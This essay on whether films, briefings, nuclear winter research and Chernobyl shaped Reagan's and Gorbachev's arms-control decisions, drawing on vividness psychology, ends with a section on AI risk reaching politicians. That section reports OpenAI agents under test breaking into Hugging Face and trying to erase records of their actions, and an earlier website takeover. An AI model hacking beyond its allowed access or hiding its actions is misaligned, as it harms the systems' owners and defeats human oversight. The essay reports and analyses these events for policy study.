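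Films came up once in the conversation, on the second morning, when Gorbachev complained that half the foreign films in Soviet cinemas were American, while American cinemas showed almost no Soviet ones. Reagan said his government could not tell cinema owners what to show and suggested that the Soviet Union set up its own distribution company, according to the National Security Archive.

Their silence about Chernobyl is only weak evidence against its influence, because negotiators seldom explain where their opinions come from. Gorbachev's private instructions matter more. In early October, according to Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev told the people preparing for the meeting that the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race beyond its strength unless it gave way on some points, and that it would lose because it was already at the limit of what it could do. These notes come close to the kind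 of document missing from the other cases, because they record a leader giving his reason, the cost of the arms race, shortly before he acted.

### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

Gorbachev left Reykjavik insisting that his proposals were a package, so the United States could not have the agreement on missiles in Europe without accepting limits on SDI. But on 30 October he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed letting the Americans test SDI components in the air and on the ground, though not in space. Gromyko considered this a serious concession. By then, as Savranskaya and Blanton note, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran was about to overwhelm Reagan's White House.

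On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. Three days earlier Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, had sent him a memo urging him to untie the package. Sakharov had publicly given similar advice in mid-February, at Velikhov's scientific forum in Moscow. He argued that SDI would collapse because it was infeasible and expensive, so the Soviet Union could ignore it and accept the cuts.

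Soviet television broadcast *The Day After* on 29 May 1987, three months after this concession, so the broadcast cannot have caused it. There is no known record of Gorbachev watching the film earlier. The broadcast could in theory have influenced his decision in July to give up the 100 warheads in Asia as well, but Mathias Rust's flight is a more obvious influence. Rust, a West German teenager, landed a light aircraft beside Red Square the day before the broadcast, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss Sokolov, his defence minister, and to weaken the generals.

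The generals had reason to object. In April Gorbachev had also agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile that Soviet officers said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. Akhromeyev complained about this in his memoir. Chernobyl may have changed how he thought about nuclear war, but he still cared a great deal about which missiles his country lost.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all their land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Neither side had to destroy the nuclear warheads, and the missiles had carried only about 4 per cent of the two arsenals. The inspections departed further from past practice, because each country could send inspectors to the other's missile bases for thirteen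 years and station them permanently outside one of its factories.

### Four explanations

In their 2000–01 article *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, the American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the best-known case that economic costs drove the Soviet retreat. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and many estimates put military spending at 15 to 20 per cent of the economy, against about 6 per cent in the United States. The Soviet Union was also cut off from the international companies that were spreading new technology. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that any Soviet leader would have had strong reasons to retreat, and that Gorbachev's new ideas appealed to his colleagues largely because the old policy had become too expensive.

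Records from 1986 support an economic explanation for the Soviet concessions. Gorbachev told Reagan that the United States "had money and could do things the Soviets could not". When Reagan complained that Moscow had not bought the grain it had promised, Gorbachev answered that falling oil prices had left the money in America and Saudi Arabia. The Chernobyl clean-up added to the economic strain that year.

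But cost explains some decisions much better than others. It gave Gorbachev a reason to want an end to the arms race and to fear SDI. It explains the INF Treaty and the test moratorium less well, because both saved little. Medium-range missiles were a small part of the military budget, and Soviet defence spending kept rising until about 1988.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, instead emphasizes the contacts that scientists and doctors on both sides built up over decades. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he argues that these contacts mattered once a Soviet leader was willing to listen. Soviet power was so concentrated that an adviser who persuaded the general secretary could change policy quickly. This explanation fits the test moratorium and the seismologists better than any other, because Velikhov's part in them is well documented and the economic gain was negligible.

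Evangelista's argument also helps explain Gorbachev's decision to separate INF from SDI, though this is less certain. Von Hippel discusses Sakharov's speech alongside the decision but acknowledges that others had been giving Gorbachev the same advice in private. In October 1987 von Hippel and three Europeans wrote to Gorbachev proposing cuts in tanks, strike aircraft and artillery, and he replied that this was very close to his own thinking. The letter may have persuaded him, or he may already have agreed. Evangelista's argument also does less to explain why failures came when they did, since Velikhov still had access to Gorbachev when the moratorium ended.

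The argument that Western pressure produced Soviet concessions is strongest for the missiles in Europe. The INF Treaty removed the Pershing IIs, which Gorbachev later compared to a gun held to the head. If NATO had called off its deployment in 1983, it would have had no comparable missiles to trade. But the pressure took years to work, and at first it led Soviet negotiators to walk out of the talks.

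The claim that SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions is less convincing. Fear of SDI made Gorbachev refuse an agreement at Reykjavik, and he signed the INF Treaty while SDI continued. His scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile defence cheaply. Von Hippel also believes that the American freeze movement impressed Gorbachev and his advisers, who had thought the arms industry ran the United States and now saw an opposing force they might negotiate with.

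Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons explains why the talks at Reykjavik went so far. Few other presidents would have answered a Soviet offer to scrap long-range weapons by proposing to scrap the rest. His wish also helps to explain why the treaty eliminated the missiles instead of limiting them, since he had asked for zero in 1981. It does not explain why Gorbachev stopped testing in 1985. Reagan's government did not adopt his goal. After Reykjavik the White House drafted a directive that left out his statements welcoming abolition and kept only his aim of eliminating ballistic missiles. Reagan signed it on 3 November, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that even eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

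| Decision | Explanation that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of August 1985 | Ideas and scientific contacts | It was also good publicity |
| Renewal of May 1986 | Chernobyl | Gorbachev needed to repair his image |
| On-site inspection | Ideas and contacts, with some help from Chernobyl | The Americans had always demanded it |
| Offers at Reykjavik | Cost for Gorbachev, abolition for Reagan | Gorbachev wanted abolition too |
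| Separating INF from SDI | Advice from Yakovlev, Sakharov and others | Cost gave him reason to want a quick agreement |
| INF Treaty | NATO's missiles and Reagan's zero option | Earlier Soviet leaders had refused the same terms |

The explanations overlap, since a leader short of money may be more willing to listen to a physicist who tells him that an expensive weapon is unnecessary. Chernobyl may also have strengthened a view Gorbachev already held. He had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons before the reactor exploded, and the accident showed him the kind of disaster he wanted to prevent. After it, his ministers and generals could no longer assure him that they had everything under control.

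## Research on vividness, and how the cases compare

Gorbachev had to manage a real nuclear disaster, while Reagan knew nuclear war only from films, briefings and exercises. People who credit any of these experiences with changing policy usually assume that a vivid account of a danger changes minds when figures do not. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s and found a smaller, less reliable effect than most people expect.

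### Judging likelihood by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it misleads people when something is memorable for another reason.

In one of their ten studies, students listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Students asked to write down the names remembered on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 students judged whether their list contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In a different study, 152 people judged whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter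 of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because words are easier to think of by their first letter. Offering people money for accurate answers made no difference.

These questions all had right answers, unlike the question of how likely a nuclear war is. Near the end of the article, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that many readers must have thought an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one. They offered this as an everyday observation and did not test it. Ten years later, other researchers used surveys about *The Day After* to test something similar and got conflicting results on whether people's estimates had risen.

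Two other untested suggestions by Tversky and Kahneman fit the leaders quite well. They cited a 1962 study in which people who managed flood plains seemed unable to imagine a flood worse than those they had lived through. Nobody in the Politburo had lived through a nuclear war, and Gorbachev later expressed the power of a missile as a number of Chernobyls. They also thought people in a conflict find their own moods and plans easier to imagine than their opponent's. Reagan's diary entry of November 1983 may be an example, since he knew he had no wish to attack the Soviet Union and found it absurd that Soviet leaders feared he might.

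### Whether vivid messages persuade people

A film could make nuclear war seem more likely without changing anybody's opinion of nuclear weapons. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on whether vivid messages persuade people better than plain ones. They concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, 2016).

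Taylor and Thompson suggested that laboratories might miss a real effect of vividness because participants know they are supposed to pay attention, and so attend to a plain message as much as a vivid one. At home, where other things compete for attention, people might notice a vivid message more. In 1993 Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly tested this by letting some participants attend to whatever they liked while a recorded message played. To the researchers' surprise, the vivid message persuaded these participants less than the plain one did. Frey and Eagly thought the colourful language had made listeners picture things that had little to do with the argument.

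Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), followed this up by varying how well the images fitted the message. They gave each of 45 students one of three texts about health. The plain text said that alcohol slows people's reactions, making accidents more likely. One vivid text warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other said that reactions would slow "to a snail's pace". Students who read about the bloody accidents remembered about 6.5 of the arguments, compared with 4.2 for each of the other texts. The groups were small, and students can remember an argument without accepting it. In a second experiment, on publicising terrorist threats to airlines, vivid images that did not fit the argument made readers worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

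The images of burning cities in *The Day After* can illustrate the case for either disarmament or deterrence. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argue that vividness brings information to mind, and that its effect depends on whether that information is favourable. On this view, a vivid film would strengthen whatever case a viewer already had in mind. That would explain why Hopkins, the White House official who called the film powerful, immediately drafted a better defence of deterrence.

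Taylor and Thompson studied vividness again in 1988, with two other psychologists, and found that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive even though those messages had changed their own attitudes no more than plain ones had. The psychologists called the vividness effect "illusory". Their finding may help explain why so many people have been sure that *The Day After* changed Reagan's mind or the public's, since viewers who find a film powerful can easily assume that it changed somebody.

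Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that, on average, vivid messages moved people's attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely opinions vary) more than plain ones did, and their intentions by 0.39. With an effect of 0.31, about 62 per cent of those who received the vivid message would score above the average of those who received the plain one, compared with 50 per cent if vividness made no difference.

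The true effect is probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They had also left out experiments whose authors reported no significant effect without giving the numbers, which probably raised the average. Results varied widely between experiments. Vividness changed attitudes less when the subject was unpleasant, as nuclear war is, and more when people could remember the information afterwards. Personal testimony seemed to change intentions more than other kinds of vividness, though only five of the experiments on intentions had used it.

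About four-fifths of the experiments used students, and most of the messages concerned products or health. None involved anyone in Reagan's position, a 72-year-old president who had held opinions about nuclear weapons for decades and whose staff briefed him every morning. The research cannot settle how a film affected Reagan, but it does make it unreasonable to assume that a strong impression must have changed his policy.

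### How leaders judge their rivals

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied leaders directly, though she asked how they judge a rival state's intentions rather than how they learn about dangers. Her *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and on interviews with former officials. Its three cases are Carter's view of the Soviet Union, the view of the Soviet Union in Reagan's second term, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

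She compared three explanations of how leaders judge a rival's plans. They might look at actions that require some sacrifice, such as withdrawing troops, because a state with hostile plans would be less likely to take them. They might look at the rival's weapons. Or, as she argues, they might focus mainly on information that fits their expectations or makes a strong personal impression, including private conversations that require no sacrifice from the rival.

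Reagan fits Yarhi-Milo's argument fairly well. He repeatedly gave his meetings with Gorbachev as a reason for trusting him, and wrote in his memoir of a "chemistry" between them. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union. When some of them received exit permits, he saw this as a sign of real change, although Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. American intelligence agencies judged the Soviet Union mainly by its military strength. In their joint estimates, they treated Gorbachev's offers as tactics until mid-1989, a year after Reagan had said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. Yarhi-Milo finds that the estimates had little effect on Reagan or Shultz.

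Weinberger knew of the same concessions but concluded that Soviet aims had not changed. He had started with a harsher view than Reagan or Shultz, and he had spent less time with Soviet leaders. Either difference could explain his opinion, so his case does not show how much personal contact alone matters.

Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev did not change his mind quickly. A month after they first met, in Geneva, he still thought Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said he had no illusions about Soviet intentions. His view changed in 1987 and 1988, when Gorbachev accepted the American terms on INF, began to leave Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections at home. Yarhi-Milo accepts that these actions also mattered. The most likely explanation is that liking Gorbachev made Reagan readier to believe the concessions were genuine.

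Personal impressions can also mislead. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Some of Chamberlain's ministers had paid more attention to Hitler's record of broken promises.

### The cases side by side

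The table puts the five questions to each case. It divides nuclear winter between the two capitals because the evidence is so different.

| Case | Did the leader meet it? | Did he react at the time? | What changed afterwards? | Does a document link them? | What else could explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* (Reagan) | Yes, 10 October 1983 | Yes: "greatly depressed" | Milder tone by January 1984; same arms offers | No | Shultz's diplomacy, new adviser, election |
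| War-plan briefing (Reagan) | Yes, 18 November 1983 | Yes: "a most sobering experience" | Same milder tone; no known change to the plan | No | As for the film |
| Able Archer 83 (Reagan) | Unclear; he heard of Soviet fear, but perhaps not of the alert | Diary on Soviet fear, cause uncertain | Milder tone; wish to meet Soviet leader | Partly: 1984 diary links Soviet fear, not the exercise, to a meeting | Travellers' reports, McFarlane, Shultz |
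| *WarGames* (Reagan) | Yes, 4 June 1983 | Probably: a question to Vessey | Computer security directive, September 1984 | Only an account published in 2016 | Real hackers, NSA's ambitions, an old directive to revise |
| Nuclear winter (Reagan) | Yes, by February 1984 | Yes: "theoretically possible" | Nothing known | No; he cited it in support of SDI | No change to explain |
| Nuclear winter (Gorbachev) | Probably by 1985 | No record found | Abolition plan, January 1986 | Only later interviews that name no decision | Military's draft plan, cost, publicity |
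| Chernobyl (Gorbachev) | Yes, he ran the response | Yes, in public and in the Politburo | Test moratorium renewed; inspection accepted in practice | Partly: one speech covered the accident and the moratorium | Earlier offers, scientific advisers, need for good publicity |

No known document from these cases shows the leader citing the material as his reason for a decision before he made it. Chernobyl comes closest, because Gorbachev discussed the accident and renewed the moratorium in the same speech. There is better evidence that cost influenced Gorbachev, because he gave it as a reason while preparing his offers for Reykjavik.

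How strongly a leader reacted is a poor guide to what he did next. A dull question Reagan asked a general may have mattered more than the emotional entries in his diary, which get the most attention because they are easy to remember.

### Goals and urgency

Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before autumn 1983, and the events of that season at most made the goal more urgent to him. The best evidence for this is his new interest in reassuring Moscow, which followed reports of Soviet fear more closely than the film.

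Gorbachev's case is harder to judge. Chernobyl cannot have given him the goal of abolition, because he had announced it three months earlier. Nuclear winter research could have helped to form that goal, since he said he knew of it before he came to power. But there is little record of his private views on nuclear weapons before then, so nobody can compare his opinions before and after he heard of the research.

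Historians could better test the claim about urgency by counting how often Reagan mentioned nuclear war in meeting minutes from the year before and the year after October 1983. If the film or the briefing made nuclear war more salient to him, he should have raised it more often afterwards, including in meetings about other subjects. The count would be tedious and the minutes are incomplete, but the result would still be stronger evidence than a memoir.

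Both leaders also used new evidence to support policies they already favoured. Reagan wrote that the film showed the need for a deterrent, and he cited nuclear winter in defence of SDI. Gorbachev used Chernobyl to argue for the disarmament he had already proposed. One would predict this from Yarhi-Milo's argument about expectations.

Someone who thinks deterrence prevents war has a reason to value it more after learning that a war would be even worse than he thought. This reasoning becomes a problem when no finding could count against the policy, and Weinberger's report on nuclear winter came close to that position.

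New information seems to have influenced Reagan most on subjects where he had no settled opinion. He had no known policy on computer security before he saw *WarGames*. He also seems to have given little thought to whether Soviet leaders really feared him, and in June 1984 he wrote that perhaps they did. He had been thinking about the horror of nuclear war for decades, so he had less to learn from *The Day After*.

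### What went with a decision

Two decisions in the table, the computer security directive and the renewed moratorium, are plausible effects of a shock because they followed it closely or fit its subject well. In both cases the leader had a specific, easy remedy that he could order himself. A leader alarmed about nuclear war in general has no comparable remedy.

A trusted messenger seems to help, but mainly when he brings a proposal. Vessey's staff passed Reagan's question about *WarGames* to an official with a solution, and Velikhov brought Gorbachev a way to verify the test ban. Sagan had a proposal too, but he was a public critic of Reagan's policies, and no one close to the president took it up. Reagan fully trusted Weinberger and Vessey, who gave him the war-plan briefing, but they had no reason to suggest changing a plan he had asked for.

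Direct experience is harder to assess because Chernobyl is the only case of it. Managing the disaster for months probably affected Gorbachev more than a calculation could. But the disaster also cost his government money and left him with a scandal, so the effect of his experience can't be separated from the effect of the political consequences.

Treaties depended heavily on a willing counterpart, since Gorbachev accepted much the same INF terms that Brezhnev's negotiators had refused. After Reagan's milder speech of January 1984, there was no summit for 22 months, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader. If the film did make Reagan keener to negotiate, it would have had almost no effect on policy if Gorbachev had not come to power. But the directive and the moratorium did not need another country's agreement.

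Of the four features, a specific remedy is most consistently associated with a decision. This pattern rests on only two plausible decisions, so it is a hypothesis to test on other cases.

### The limits of the comparison

Seven cases and two leaders are too few to separate the possible causes, and the cases are not independent. The shocks of autumn 1983 came so close together that the table in effect lists one change of tone three times. Gorbachev heard about nuclear winter, Chernobyl and the cost of the arms race within a few years, from overlapping groups of advisers.

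The choice of cases is a more serious problem. They are well known because somebody claimed they changed history, which favours vivid events that came before a famous treaty. Few people study the briefings that a president forgot. The weekend Reagan watched *The Day After*, he also watched a James Bond film about stolen nuclear warheads, but nobody has written a book about that film's effect on his policy. A fair test would start with everything a leader saw on the subject and count how often his policy changed.

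Other leaders saw similar material and did not change course. In November 1960 President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported to him on the first version of the SIOP, which called for far more destruction than Kistiakowsky thought necessary. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, Eisenhower told an aide that it had frightened the devil out of him. He still approved the plan within weeks, though he had less than two months left in office, which may explain why he did not have it rewritten.

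Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, is a closer comparison because she faced many of the same events as Reagan. She knew about Gordievsky's reports of Soviet fear and wanted her officials to discuss the danger with the Americans. She favoured talking to Moscow, and invited Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, before he became leader. But she accepted American cruise missiles in Britain and kept buying the Trident missile system. The Reykjavik summit alarmed her because Reagan had been willing to give up so many weapons, and she flew to Camp David a month later to get him to reaffirm deterrence. In Moscow the following March, she told Gorbachev that a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous.

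## How AI risk has reached political leaders

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have reached American politicians in most of the ways that warnings about nuclear war reached Reagan and Gorbachev. A president watched a thriller about AI at Camp David, a vice-president read a scenario, and scientists wrote a review for governments. A real incident occurred in July 2026, and in September scientists and company heads took their case to Congress and the United Nations. The AI danger that people most often compare with nuclear war is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them.

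The five questions apply here too, but the evidence is thinner. Historians can read Reagan's diary and the minutes of many of his meetings, while the private papers of the presidents who have dealt with AI are still closed. The available evidence is mostly interviews, speeches and press reports. They date from the time of the events, which is a strength, but the speakers were addressing an audience.

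### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to give the government their safety test results. That day the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by Fortune (2023), that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. The film's villain is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes.

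The story came from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about", which suggests Biden was worried before he saw the film. Two days later, another Fortune article claimed that the Entity had "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. Writers have exaggerated Reagan's diary entry on *The Day After* in the same way.

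Reed is a better witness than any we have for the *WarGames* story, because he was in the room and spoke within a few months. But he also had a reason to tell his story. He later convened the council of officials that followed up Biden's executive order on AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), and a story about a president worrying about AI while watching a film helps win support for an AI policy.

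The film can hardly have inspired the order. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced safety promises from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Fortune also reported that Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, that his cabinet discussed it at two more, and that he questioned executives and campaigners at several gatherings. On the Thursday before he signed, a meeting to finish the text, scheduled for half an hour, lasted 70 minutes. The order does mention systems that might evade human control through deception, as the Entity does, but researchers had been discussing that possibility for years.

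President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Vance and AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a scenario called *AI 2027* with four colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, and the Americans in charge of them must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing to stay ahead of China, and AI kills everyone. In the other they slow down, and people keep control.

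Vice-President JD Vance seems to have read Kokotajlo's paper. The *New York Times* published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), on 15 May. Douthat's interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), followed six days later. In it, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (quoted in Zvi's newsletter, *AI #117*). He did not give the title, but Kokotajlo had been on the programme the week before.

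Vance's reaction was mild. He said "I'm worried about this stuff" after describing a world in which bank accounts were no longer secure and AI had disrupted communications in space. He talked longest about teenagers who might prefer chatbots to people. He discussed loss of control only when Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Critics of the nuclear freeze had raised the same objection about the Soviet Union.

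The scenario's characters face this dilemma, so Vance could have taken the point from Kokotajlo, but he could equally have held that view already. At a summit in Paris that February, two months before Kokotajlo published, Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July 2025 the administration called its plan for AI "Winning the Race". No policy is known to have changed because of the scenario.

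Zvi found Vance's answer much better than expected because it left room for a pause if China joined in. That is a generous reading of "I don't know", but by saying on the record that he couldn't rule out a pause, Vance showed that he had at least considered one. The scenario may also have had the opposite effect, since a reader who believes that the most advanced AI will decide the future has a strong reason to want it first. Zvi also notes that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had read *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI would soon be extremely dangerous and that the United States had to build it before China did.

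In Rome, Vance told Douthat that the Church, unlike the American government, was equipped to give moral leadership on AI. A year later, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on the technology, and Vance praised it (*Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*, 2026).

### Forecasts and calculations

The nearest equivalent to SCOPE's assessment of nuclear winter is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts in writing it. They thought progress in AI up to 2030 could stall for lack of data or electricity, continue at its present speed, or speed up sharply if AI systems began to do much of the research themselves.

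Estimates of nuclear winter also varied widely, but scientists could trace the uncertainty to particular steps in a calculation. They could then measure the burnable material in a city or run competing models of the smoke from its fires.

Nobody can yet do this for loss of control. Researchers can count how often an AI system breaks its instructions in a test, but they have no accepted way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from that count. The chance also depends on systems that do not exist yet and on how companies and governments use them. AI systems also change every few months, much faster than the wood and plastic in cities that nuclear winter researchers study.

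Warnings about AI also rest on expert forecasts. In NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, describes how these forecasts have shortened. People used to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, in 30 or 50 years. Later they said 10 or 20, and now many researchers say a few. These are informed opinions, and a politician who dislikes them can find others. No head of government is known to have given Bengio's report as a reason for a decision.

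Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think AI resembles nuclear winter in one important way, as a disturbance that spreads through many systems with uncertain results. Their 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is summarised in *Today's AI Threat* by CISAC, their university's security centre. It responds to a one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. They point to disinformation, political polarisation and fake images as harms that have already begun.

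Their comparison with nuclear winter fits how uncertain the harms are better than it fits what causes them. A nuclear winter would begin with a decision to fire nuclear weapons, and everyone would notice. The harms they list build up slowly and have many other causes, so a leader could easily overlook them. They also wrote more than two years before AI systems produced a sudden event for politicians to react to.

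### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program that uses other software to carry out a long task by itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. According to NDTV Profit, the agents also tried to erase the records of their actions. Other incidents came to light over the following weeks. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's models had taken over a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks without telling the public.

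Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an "AI kill switch" bill in response to the break-in, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean report that draws on NBC News. The bill would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown. SBS also reports that the break-in led senior members of both parties to reopen talks on older proposals for regulating AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped to bring forward a bill on catastrophic risks but said it was unclear whether the parties could agree. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI itself was the most supportive of these talks.

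The link between shock and response is clearer here than in most of the nuclear cases, but the response is only a set of bills. A kill switch is a specific remedy, as were the computer security directive and Gorbachev's renewed test moratorium, but it has made little progress. Reagan could sign a directive on his own, but a bill has to pass Congress. When John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to pass a separate kill-switch bill quickly by unanimous consent, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected.

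Hinton called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". Both began with a test that went wrong, but Gorbachev had to deal with Chernobyl for months. The break-in involved two private companies, and Trump did not have to manage it and lost little by leaving it to others.

### Appeals to Congress and the Security Council

*Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, invited members of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September about what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that, besides Hinton, he had lined up Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in.

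Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, thought only a few minutes were left to gain any meaningful control over AI agents. Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior independent species should be taken seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

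Kennedy was the only Republican who came, and he already wanted a law of his own. Sanders had been warning about AI for years, mainly about jobs, children and the power of a few rich men, and by 4 September he had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The briefing may have strengthened the views of people who already agreed with Hinton, but most of those who might have blocked a law stayed away. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that a briefing, unlike a formal hearing, leaves no minutes or sworn testimony. To learn what influenced anyone in the room, historians will have to rely on what the participants chose to tell reporters.

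A week later, on 23 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), though he also warned against "doomerism" and promised a middle path. Amodei called AI a possible risk to humanity as a whole. According to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*, he wanted states to begin with narrow agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models, ways for states to check each other's promises, and a system for telling other countries about serious incidents.

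Two other speakers drew different lessons. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had defended itself using a Chinese AI model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. He concluded that the world needed more open AI. Bengio, who now also co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, disputed the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it.

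The break-in gave the speakers a vivid example, but the council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

### Trump's accord and the talks with China

Trump had rejected their main request the day before they spoke. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He called the technology amazing, said it would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and promised to encourage it while the Department of Justice watched it closely.

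On 29 September, though, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised four layers of checks:

- Controls on what its models can do and how they behave, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team to make sure those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
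- A committee of its board to oversee the rest and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

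The events of the summer probably influenced one clause of the accord, in which the companies promised to make sure that their models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways, as happened at Hugging Face. Hindustan Times also connects the accord with reports of agents going rogue. But the companies may have wanted that clause more than Trump did, since their own models had caused the embarrassment. Trump talked more about winning. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Reagan had similarly made nuclear winter part of his case for SDI.

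The talks with China also began before the break-in. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Losing that control is the central danger in *WarGames*. According to *AI Radar #27*, from the newsletter Against Moloch, AI safety came up again when Trump visited China in the spring of 2026. Before Xi came to Washington in September, officials were discussing a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. After the summit the Americans announced such a channel, along with a dialogue on "super intelligence".

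The break-in may explain why the officials concentrated on incidents. Starting there also makes sense because a government gives up little by promising to report accidents, and the promise protects it from the other side's panic. That is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, long before they agreed to destroy any. Trump soon seemed to back away from anything broader than incidents, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October.

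The table puts the five questions to the AI cases.

| Case | Did the leader meet it? | Did he react at the time? | What changed afterwards? | Does a document link them? | What else could explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
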